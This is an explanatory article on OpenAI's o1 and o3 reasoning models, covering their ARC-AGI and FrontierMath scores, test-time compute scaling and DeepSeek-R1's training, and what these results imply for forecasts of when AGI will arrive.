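# OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models as evidence about when AGI will arrive

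## The models, the two benchmarks and the question

o1 and o3 are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 three months later. Both models reason at length in writing before they answer, and both did much better than their predecessors at mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. Some observers took the o3 results in particular as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was closer than they had thought. AGI here means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

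A high score alone is not enough to judge whether those observers were right, because we also need to compare how probable the scores were if AGI is near with how probable they were if it is far off.

### How the new models work

Every such model begins with pretraining. A training program has the model predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever the prediction is off. Until 2024, the main way to get a better model was to pretrain a larger one on more text with more computing power. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, the researcher who devised one of the two benchmarks, described the approach of 2019 to 2023 as "take the same architecture, train a bigger version on more data".

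A chain of thought is the text that a model writes between the question and its answer. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and do a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each one. A model that has to answer at once can therefore do very little calculation on a hard problem. If it writes out steps first, it can do more, and each step can build on the ones before. Older models could also do this when a user told them to work step by step, but they weren't very good at it.

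OpenAI improved the chain of thought through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a reward. For a mathematics problem, the program can simply reward a final number that matches the known answer. OpenAI has not published most details of its own procedure. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to catch and correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when the current one was failing. Models trained like this are called reasoning models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini as the first.

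Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers, as opposed to the power used to train it. It increases when the chain of thought gets longer, or when the model attempts the same question many times and a rule such as a majority vote picks the final answer. OpenAI reported that o1 grew more accurate both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each answer. This matters to forecasters because test-time compute is a new thing to spend money on. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, describes the older scaling laws as a way to trade training compute for better predictions, and the new ones as a way to trade test-time compute for better decisions.

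### Two models with one name

OpenAI released o1-preview in ChatGPT and to selected developers on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 followed in December. On 20 December, the company presented o3 with benchmark scores. (It skipped "o2", the name of a telecoms company.) SiliconANGLE reported the same day that OpenAI had not explained how o3 works or said when customers might get it (*OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores*, 2024). OpenAI released a model named o3 on 16 April 2025, alongside the smaller o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). It has since removed both from ChatGPT.

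The o3 that went on sale in April is not the o3 of December. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs Chollet's benchmark, had tested the December model and now calls it o3-preview. OpenAI confirmed the substitution, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists what had changed:

- The released o3 is a different model from the one ARC Prize tested.
- It accepts images, whereas o3-preview handled only text.
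- Its users cannot call on the amount of test-time compute that o3-preview had available.
- OpenAI had trained o3-preview on part of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It did not train the released model on them directly, though ARC Prize thinks some exposure likely because the puzzles are public.
- OpenAI tuned the released model for chat and for use in products.

The released o3 also scored well below o3-preview on the same benchmark. The December scores therefore come from a system that OpenAI never sold and that outsiders could not retest. This does not make the scores false, since ARC Prize ran its own test on puzzles it had withheld. But combining the December score with the price or everyday behaviour of the April model describes a model that never existed. Below, "o3-preview" means the December system and "released o3" means the April one.

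### The puzzles and the problems

Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, when he worked at Google. He objected to existing tests because a system can do very well at a single task if its developers give it enough examples, and its score then reflects those examples more than any ability to handle something new. His puzzles are meant to be trivial for people, and each has its own rule.

A solver usually sees about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule, then draw the grid it produces from a new starting grid. The benchmark's successor keeps this format, and the paper on it, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), gives the maximum grid size as 30 by 30 cells and the maximum number of colours as ten. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, describes one puzzle where the solver must draw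 a line between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that the line crosses. o3-preview failed this puzzle, though most people would see the rule in a few seconds.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page lists 400 public puzzles for training, 400 for evaluation, and two withheld sets of 100. ARC Prize tests commercial models on one of the withheld sets, called "semi-private", because their makers could have trained them on the public puzzles. OpenAI's o3-preview scored 87.5% on that set using very high test-time compute.

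FrontierMath is hard for people as well. Epoch AI built it with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes it as hundreds of new, unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, the problems range from undergraduate level to research level, with the hardest added later.

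One of the published samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* defines a sequence of whole numbers in which each term depends on the four before it, through coefficients of up to twelve digits, such as 198,130,309,625. The solver has to find the smallest prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the *p*-adic integers. The *p*-adic integers are a number system in which two whole numbers count as close together when a high power of *p* divides their difference. The condition therefore means, roughly, that terms must be close together in this sense when their positions in the sequence are.

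The solution uses the roots of a polynomial that governs the sequence. If the extension works because all four roots leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*, then *p* must divide both 370,639,958 and 198,130,309,621, which come directly from the coefficients. The only prime that divides both is 9811. Most of the written solution explains why the condition on the roots is the right one, which this calculation assumes.

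The marking program does not require any of that explanation. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, the model submits a short piece of code that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none if it is wrong or missing. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to prevent lucky guesses by choosing answers that a solver would have less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics. This protects against blind guesses, but less well against a solver that has a good hunch about the roots, factorises two numbers and never proves anything.

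OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. The company had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of it, which is a reason to examine the figure more closely.

### Near, far and the ratio between them

The near hypothesis is that AGI arrives by the end of 2031, and the far hypothesis is that it arrives later or never. Exactly one of them is true, so a person who gives the near hypothesis a probability of 25% must give the far hypothesis 75%.

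The dividing year of 2031 is a choice, but it falls near the middle of forecasters' opinions at the time. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong written shortly after the o3 announcement, reports that the "strong AGI" forecast on the prediction site Metaculus had dropped by about a year to mid-2031, after moving between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. That forecast uses its own definition of AGI, which includes passing a long Turing test and assembling a model car.

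To see how a result should change a belief, it is easiest to use odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, because the near hypothesis gets one part and the far hypothesis three. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a very short form:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the near hypothesis divided by its probability under the far hypothesis. If someone judges the o3 scores to be 1.5 times as probable under the near hypothesis as under the far one, odds of 1 to 3 become 1.5 to 3, or 1 to 2, and their belief in the near hypothesis rises from 25% to 33%. If the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 3 and the belief rises to 50%.

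How surprising a result is depends on its overall probability, which cancels out when the two hypotheses are compared, so the formula doesn't measure surprise. The figures in this table are invented, and every row starts from a belief of 25%.

| Probability of the result if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is far | Overall probability | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "near" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
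| 2% | 2% | 2% | 1 | 25% |
| 6% | 2% | 3% | 3 | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 45% | 3 | 50% |

The forecast probability stays the same in the top row, even though the result had only a one-in-fifty chance of occurring, and doubles in the bottom row, where the result surprises almost nobody.

The o3 scores could have been nearly as likely in a world where AGI is decades away, even though they came as a shock and ARC Prize wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need an update. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave one reason in a comment quoted in *o3 oh my*, a newsletter post on the announcement. He thought people were reading too much into the ARC-AGI result, because AI has a long history of benchmarks that supposedly required superintelligence until a system beat them and turned out to be underwhelming. If systems regularly beat such benchmarks without AGI following soon after,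 then the probability of the result given that AGI is far off cannot be tiny, and the likelihood ratio in favor of near AGI cannot be huge.

The ratio also depends on what a person means by "far", which includes both 2033 and never. If someone thinks "far" most likely means the 2030s, they should expect 2024 to look much the same under both hypotheses, so almost any result from that year will have a ratio close to 1. o3 is much stronger evidence for someone who takes "far" to mean that language models are a dead end, because they should have thought a high score on unfamiliar puzzles very unlikely.

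Finally, the two benchmark scores are not independent evidence, because they come from the same line of models and the same training method. If each score alone had a ratio of 1.5, multiplying the ratios would give 2.25 and a belief of 43%, but multiplying is only correct if knowing the first score made the second no easier to predict. Someone who knew that o3 had done extremely well on one test would have expected it to do well on the other.

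### What people dispute

The disagreements about o1 and o3 are mostly about the likelihood ratio, even when nobody uses the term. One is about cost. ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5 to solve one of its puzzles, while by its own estimate the run that scored 87.5% used thousands of dollars of computing per puzzle. A sceptic can argue that a company willing to spend that much would have got a striking score in 2024 whether or not AGI was close. One reply is that computing gets cheaper, and ARC Prize expected the price to fall a great deal within months or a few years.

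Reinforcement learning works best when the reward is clear, as it is when a program can mark an answer right or wrong. Every task in both benchmarks can be marked this way, but plenty of intellectual work, such as devising a negotiating strategy or writing history, cannot. OpenAI's own figures gave some grounds from the start for doubting that the gains would extend to such work. When OpenAI asked people to compare unlabelled answers from o1-preview and the older GPT-4o, they preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some tasks that were mainly about language. If the gains are limited to tasks that can be marked automatically, high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath are roughly what one would expect under the far hypothesis too.

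The last dispute is over whether pretraining was stalling. Chollet argued that no amount of extra computing power spent on GPT-4 would have produced the o3 result, and that further progress would have to come from new ideas. If he was right, the success of the new method supports the near hypothesis but the failure of the old one counts against it, and anyone whose early date for AGI had rested on ever larger pretraining runs would have to consider both. OpenAI was more optimistic. It said in April 2025 that reinforcement learning was improving with more computing power in the same way pretraining had, which would give developers a second way to make progress even if pretraining had stalled.

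## Thinking longer: how o1 turned computing power into accuracy

When OpenAI announced o1, it outlined the training but left out the training problems, the reward rule and the amount of compute. It also showed users only a summary of the raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Outsiders had to infer the rest. *o1 a technical primer* considers four hypotheses and concludes that training made the model better at trying out alternative lines of reasoning in its own text, with no separate program exploring them while it answers.

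The best guide to the details is a paper about a different model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics exam where OpenAI had reported 79.2% for the December version of o1. DeepSeek's simple recipe was therefore enough to match o1 on that exam, though OpenAI may have used a different one.

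### Sixteen attempts at one problem

The exam is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which sets fifteen problems for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number below 1,000. *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, by Rush and Ritter, uses this problem as an example. S(*n*) is defined by listing every ordered pair of equal-sized subsets of the numbers from 1 to *n*, counting the elements the two subsets in each pair share, and adding up the counts. The task is to write S(2022)/S(2021) as a fraction in lowest terms, add its numerator and denominator, and give the last three digits of the sum.

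Counting the pairs that share one particular element and multiplying by *n* gives S(*n*) = *n* × C(2*n*−2, *n*−1), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The ratio simplifies to (2022 × 8082)/2021², whose top and bottom add up to 20,426,245. The answer is the last three digits, 245, which is all a marking program has to check.

DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, learned from problems of this kind by reinforcement learning alone:

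1. The training program gives a pretrained model a problem and an instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer. The model makes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A fixed rule rewards each attempt for a correct final answer, and separately for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Nothing marks the reasoning itself.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's own reward and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
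4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive result become more probable and those with a negative result less so, with a limit on how far one adjustment can go.

Each training step covered 32 problems, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach 245, and count only the reward for correctness. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Guo and colleagues credit pretraining for this, because DeepSeek's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. They also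 found that some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned indirectly from those models.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, though no rule rewarded length. Longer answers left room to check a step or start again, and attempts that did so were presumably right more often. At one point in training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often, usually just before it reconsidered a step. When the researchers doubled the maximum length late in the run, accuracy and length both jumped, which is fairly direct evidence that the old limit had been holding the model back.

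The finished R1 writes more on harder questions without being told to, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A majority vote among several answers also raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

### What OpenAI's two charts show

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other against test-time compute, and in both, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line. The horizontal axes have no numbers and are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor.

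The tick marks on a logarithmic axis bunch together in a regular pattern, which makes it possible to count the tenfold steps even without numbers. The test-time chart covers roughly two of them, and accuracy goes from about 20% to about 80%. If 100 times the compute buys 60 percentage points, each tenfold increase buys 30:

accuracy in % ≈ 20 + 30 × log₁₀(compute ÷ starting compute)

A doubling of compute then adds about 9 points. If reaching 20% takes 1 unit of compute, reaching 50% takes 10 and reaching 80% takes 100. The line can't continue for long, since another tenfold increase would put accuracy at 110%, so it must be the middle of an S-shaped curve. The training chart rises about half as steeply, and how far developers can scale training compute is a separate question.

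OpenAI also published AIME scores for several ways of using the same model:

| Model | One attempt | Commonest of 64 answers | Best of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

The 9.3% for GPT-4o comes from the announcement's appendix; the main text gives 12%. OpenAI got the 93% by ranking the 1,000 candidate answers with a scoring function it had trained, not by taking a vote.

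Using 64 times the compute for voting raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points, or a little over 2 points for each tenfold increase. It raised o1's score by 9 points, or about 5 per tenfold increase. Both rates are far below the 30 points per tenfold increase on OpenAI's chart. o1 had less room to improve because it started at 74%, but GPT-4o had plenty of room and still improved little.

### How much of this was brute force?

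Two months before o1 appeared, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested a crude way to use more computing power at test time in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave ordinary language models the same problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On a set of real software faults, where a program can test each proposed repair, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase in attempts. A very small model went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts. Coverage often rose in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts.

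Coverage is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right attempt. On a set of mathematics problems with no automatic check, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by voting and by having another model rate them, but their best score over the same range rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting fails when the right answer is rare. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

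A version of o1 with extra training in programming showed the same kind of gain. On the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it scored 213 points when allowed 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two sets of curves in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Having to multiply the compute for each fixed gain in accuracy is typical of brute force, though some refined methods have the same pattern. Plain repeated sampling also gives a straight line between about 20% and 80%, so OpenAI's chart can't show whether o1 does better than repeated sampling. Ord guessed that it did, because otherwise it was hard to see why o1 had taken so long to develop. Testing this would require plotting both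 methods on the same axes over the same range of compute. The better method would have a steeper line or level off at a higher score.

DeepSeek supplied part of that comparison by testing R1 and GPT-4o on 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% and wrote 8,793 tokens per problem on average, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Sixteen answers from GPT-4o come to about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used, yet a vote among them barely improved its score. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that the sixteen answers are independent and can't build on one another, whereas a long chain of thought can return to an earlier step and correct it. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o is not the model DeepSeek started from, and a token may take more computation on one model than on the other. It also leaves out brute force with a perfect checker, which the coverage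 curves measure. People sitting an exam don't have such a checker, though, and without one R1 scored far higher than GPT-4o.

Anyone with a language model could use repeated sampling with a checker, and doing so would have produced rising curves in 2024 whether AGI was seven years away or seventy. So only the improvement over this brute-force method can help a forecaster decide between those timelines.

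### Expensive answers as training data

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in a comment under *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that "much of the point of a model like o1 is not to deploy it". Each problem that o1 eventually solves can become a training example for its successor, so the model can be useful even if needing a hundred times the compute for each good answer makes it a poor product. The developer removes the dead ends from the chain of thought and trains the next model on the clean version, so that the new model reaches the answer sooner. That model can then spend its own test-time compute on harder problems, and the developer repeats the process.

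AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, improved in this way. Its neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead through them, and the two together play better than the network alone. The network then trains on games played with the search, which makes the next search better. Branwen thinks search alone soon stops being worthwhile, and that it is better to use its results to train a stronger network.

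The study he recommends is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 models with the AlphaZero method to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how far each model searched during play. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a model play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected test-time compute to be worth much less than training compute. He explains that a little of it can replace training because a search has to improve only one move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

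Later work supports only part of this. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but its only source for the exchange rate is Jones. And because Hex has simple rules and a clear winner, the figure of fifteen may not apply to language models at all.

If something like it does apply, the best way to use compute depends on how many answers are needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model takes 1,000 units of compute to train and 15 per answer, while another takes 10,000 to train and 1 per answer. The second uses 14 fewer units per answer, so it makes up for its extra 9,000 units of training after about 640 answers. It therefore makes sense to use the model with less training and let it think longer for a single very hard problem, but to train more for a chatbot with millions of users.

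A commenter under *o3*, a discussion post about the December announcement, used this to argue against calling test-time compute a new scaling law. A company pays for training once and every later user benefits, but the compute used for a long answer benefits only the person who asked. He therefore expected companies to increase test-time compute by far fewer factors of ten than they had increased training compute. Another commenter made Branwen's point that later users share the cost of an answer if it is used in the next round of training.

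DeepSeek tested the easier half of that claim by training smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. One with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, reached 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning reached 47.0%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. Answers that take a lot of computing power to generate can clearly improve smaller models. But every one of these models scored below R1's 79.8%, and Branwen's loop needs a successor that outperforms the model it learned from. It also needs a way to tell which answers are good enough to train on, which is easy with a numerical answer such as 245 and much harder with an essay. Branwen himself said that he was trying to work out what OpenAI believed, and that o1's training might turn out to be a trick that raises benchmark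 scores once.

### Who saw it coming

Most of the ideas behind o1 were already public. Researchers showed in 2022 that language models do better when a user asks them to think step by step, and ARC Prize's *openai o1 results* describes o1 as applying the same idea both during and after training. The combination of search and self-improvement goes back to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016. Jared Kaplan, lead author of a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, suggested that Jones compare training and test-time compute. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) then used Jones's data to predict how a Hex-playing program would perform with more test-time compute than the curve was fitted to.

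Hints also came from the companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Wired* in June 2023 that its next model would combine strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. In November 2023, during the boardroom crisis at OpenAI, the press reported on an internal project called Q* that was supposedly making progress in mathematics. A commenter under *o3* took those reports as evidence that a prototype of o1 had existed for about a year before its release, which is plausible but rests on rumour.

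On the day OpenAI released o1, Jason Rute wrote that its approach was "very reminiscent" of what already worked in machine learning for theorem proving, namely search at test time and self-improvement through reinforcement learning. His comment appears in van Doorn, Topaz and Rute's *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), a chat among people who work in that field.

This list looks stronger than it is because it contains only the ideas that worked and leaves out many other proposals for improving language models that achieved little. None of these precursors included a date or an estimate of how large the improvement would be. Someone who had read all of them in early 2024 could reasonably have thought the method would probably work eventually but been unsure whether it would work that year.

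### How probable it was under each hypothesis

By the end of 2024, some developer had a second way, besides pretraining, to turn more compute into much better results on hard tasks whose answers can be checked. If AGI arrives by 2031, a probability of 85% seems fair for this event, since seven years would leave little time to find new sources of progress.

The far hypothesis covers two different views. A person who expects AGI in the late 2030s, from systems descended from language models, should have thought the event nearly as likely, perhaps 75%. A person who thinks language models are a dead end should have given it a lower probability, but not a tiny one, perhaps 45%. AlphaGo had already beaten a world-class human player at a game with a clear winner without leading to AGI, and a mathematics problem with a known answer resembles such a game. With equal weight on the two views, the probability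 under the far hypothesis is 60%, and the likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.60, or about 1.4. This would raise a 25% belief in near AGI to 32%.

These numbers are guesses, and people who accept the same facts can choose very different ones because they describe the event differently. A sceptic would say that a model got more answers right when it was allowed more tries or more text. That was close to certain under both hypotheses, so the ratio is about 1. Branwen thinks OpenAI may have found a process in which each model trains a better one. Such a process would be far more probable under the near hypothesis, but the September 2024 results didn't establish it because they covered only one generation of models.

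People also differ in what they had already taken into account. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* suggests that estimates on forecasting sites may have moved so little because users partly expected gains from test-time compute. Someone who had raised their estimate in 2021 after reading Jones, or in 2023 after the Q* reports, had less reason to raise it again when o1 came out.

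## o3's score on ARC-AGI

Every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has its own rule, so practice is a less likely explanation for a high score on it than for a high score on the AIME.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) includes an example puzzle whose grids are black with a few coloured cells. In the finished grids, every red cell has yellow cells at its four corners, every blue cell has orange cells directly above, below, left and right of it, and cells of other colours are unchanged. The solver must apply the same rules to a new grid. If that grid has a red cell in row 3, column 3, for example, the solver must paint the cells in rows 2 and 4 of columns 2 and 4 yellow. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

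o3-preview never saw any colours. ARC Prize gives models each grid as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 2 for red and 4 for yellow, so the change around a red cell looks like this:

```
0 0 0         4 0 4
0 2 0    →    0 2 0
0 0 0         4 0 4
```

People see the pattern at a glance, but in text each cell comes a full row after the one above it, or 30 digits later in the widest grids. The model had little other help beyond the instruction, which according to *o3 oh my* was "Find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid". The OpenAI employee who wrote the prompt said he had simply picked a format that looked clean.

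### Six attempts or 1,024

ARC Prize tested o3-preview at two settings that OpenAI had chosen. The settings differed in the number of samples per puzzle, where a sample is one complete chain of thought ending in an answer.

| Puzzle set | Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 100 | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| Semi-private | 100 | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
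| Public | 400 | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| Public | 400 | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

Dividing the tokens by the number of puzzles and samples gives the average length of a sample on the semi-private set:

33.5 million ÷ (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800 tokens

5.7 billion ÷ (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700 tokens

The two lengths are practically equal, so at the larger setting o3-preview made about 170 times as many attempts and thought no longer in any of them. The score rose by 11.8 points, or a little over 5 for each tenfold increase in compute. o1 gained about as much from voting on the AIME. (The totals for the public set don't fit this pattern. They work out at about 46,000 and 23,000 tokens per sample, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.)

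ARC Prize also didn't explain how the system picked its answer from 1,024 candidates. A commenter under *o3* passed on an unconfirmed rumour that it took the most common one. If so, the extra samples would help when the right answer is rare but still more common than any single wrong one. Suppose the right grid turns up in 10% of samples and the most common wrong grid in 5%. With 1,024 samples, about 102 will be the right grid and 51 the wrong one, so the right one wins almost every time. With six samples, there is a 53% chance that none is right.

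On this account, most of the extra compute went into recovering answers that o3-preview could already produce sometimes. If so, the 75.7% score is a better guide to what the model could do than the 87.5% score, which got more attention. The 75.7% score comes from only 100 puzzles, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way.

### The right comparison

ARC Prize compared the result with the scores of OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 close to 0% and GPT-4o 5%, so o3-preview seemed to have gained 70 points in a few months.

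Other systems had done better than those models. Chollet and colleagues report 14% on the semi-private set for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model from Anthropic, and 18% for o1-preview. Programmers had scored much higher by building special systems around existing models. Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keeping those that gave the right output on the example grids. Jeremy Berman reached 53.6%. In ARC Prize's 2024 competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts programming contests, the top score on the fully private puzzles was 55.5%. MindsAI, the team that got that score, retrained a small language model on each puzzle's examples before using it to produce an answer.

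o3-preview scored about 20 points higher than these systems. That is still a large lead, particularly for a general model given a one-sentence instruction, since people had spent months fitting the other systems to these puzzles.

Whether o3-preview had reached human level depends on which people it is compared with. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. But *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 64% for people on the public evaluation puzzles, where o3-preview scored 82.8% even with six samples.

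### What Chollet concluded

Chollet thinks of an ordinary language model as a huge store of small programs. Given a prompt, the model fetches the program that fits best and applies it. This works for any task that resembles the training data, but the red-and-blue puzzle requires the solver to combine several familiar operations in a way it has never seen. He credited o3-preview with this ability, which he thought GPT models lacked. He suggested that o3-preview searches through possible chains of thought, each a kind of program written in English, until it finds one that solves the puzzle. A second model, he thought, probably judges the candidates during the search. He called this explanation speculation, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

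His verdict carries some weight because he had been a critic. In the same month, he and his colleagues wrote that progress towards AGI had stalled between 2020 and early 2024. But he had argued for years that a neural network guiding a search through programs would solve his benchmark, so this reading of o3-preview confirmed his own theory.

Chollet had two reservations about o3-preview's method. Greenblatt could run his programs on the example grids and discard those that failed, but a chain of thought in English needs an evaluator, which may be wrong about anything unfamiliar. Chollet also believed that o3-preview depended on examples of reasoning written by human experts. This dependence looked less certain a month later, when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason using rewards alone.

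Chollet did not think o3-preview was AGI. Even with 1,024 samples, it failed 34 of the 400 public puzzles, some of them very easy for people. He also expected it to score under 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2, where he thought a smart person would score over 95%. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### The 300 practice puzzles

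ARC Prize labelled o3-preview "tuned" in its results chart. OpenAI had told ARC Prize that it trained the model on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles (75%), but gave no further details.

People disagreed about whether OpenAI had made a special version of o3 for the test or had included the 300 puzzles among many other tasks when it trained the general model. One commenter under the post *o3* cited remarks by OpenAI staff to support the second possibility. Others thought the remarks were too vague to rule out reinforcement learning on the puzzles. The poster corrected the text twice before admitting to being confused.

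Training on the published puzzles was allowed. ARC Prize publishes them so that solvers can learn the format and basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The test puzzles are harder and follow different rules, but practice can still help. One commenter compared ARC-AGI to a non-verbal IQ test, where people who study how the questions work learn tricks that are fairly abstract but far from general intelligence.

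Practice matters most when comparing o3-preview with other systems. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, GPT-4o had no such practice, so the jump from 5% to 75.7% reflects both a better model and more preparation. The Kaggle systems are a fairer comparison because their makers trained them heavily on puzzles of this kind, in some cases using 400,000 artificial ones.

When ARC Prize published o3-preview's results, it had not tested a version without direct training on the puzzles, which would have shown how much that training raised the score. The closest substitute is the released o3, which scored 53% in ARC Prize's April 2025 tests, 23 points lower than o3-preview. The released o3 was a different model and used less test-time compute, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the lack of training on the puzzles. But even if all of it did, a model without that training would still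 have scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o.

Some commenters suspected something more serious, that OpenAI had trained on the test itself. The 100 semi-private puzzles had passed through OpenAI's servers when ARC Prize tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a leak. There is no evidence that OpenAI used them. ARC Prize treats a result as suspect if the public and semi-private scores differ by more than 10 points, and o3-preview's differed by 7 points in one test and 4 in the other. This check is good at detecting a model that has memorised only the public puzzles, but it would miss one that had also memorised the semi-private ones, because its two scores would be closer together.

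### Brute force, chess and Go

A fairly simple program can solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its programmer lists basic operations, such as painting the cells around an object or reflecting the grid, and the program tries sequences of them until one turns every example input into its output. The red-and-blue puzzle needs only two operations. With a list of 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two, which a computer can try quickly, but 10 billion sequences of five.

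In 2020 the best brute-force program solved 20% of the private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues later found that 49% of the puzzles had been solved by at least one team that year. They concluded that a large part of the benchmark was too easy to solve by brute force to be a useful sign of progress towards AGI. By December 2024, according to ARC Prize, a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set, above o3-preview's 75.7% on similar puzzles.

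These two figures overstate what brute force had achieved. The 49% assumes that somebody knows which team's answer to use for each puzzle, so it measures what Brown and colleagues called coverage. The 81% may have the same problem, because ARC Prize doesn't say how its ensemble would choose. Many of the entries in that ensemble also used trained language models as well as brute force. The best single brute-force program reached 40%.

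The most interesting version of the objection came from a commenter under *o3*, who thought that the use of more than 50,000 tokens per sample suggested o3-preview, too, was trying and rejecting a great many hypotheses. This kind of brute force worked in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue checked 200 million moves a second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But it failed at Go, where the possibilities multiply much faster. ARC-AGI, with its small grids and simple rules, seems closer to chess, while scientific research and everyday life probably have even more possibilities than Go. A system could therefore do well on ARC-AGI by brute force and be no closer to AGI.

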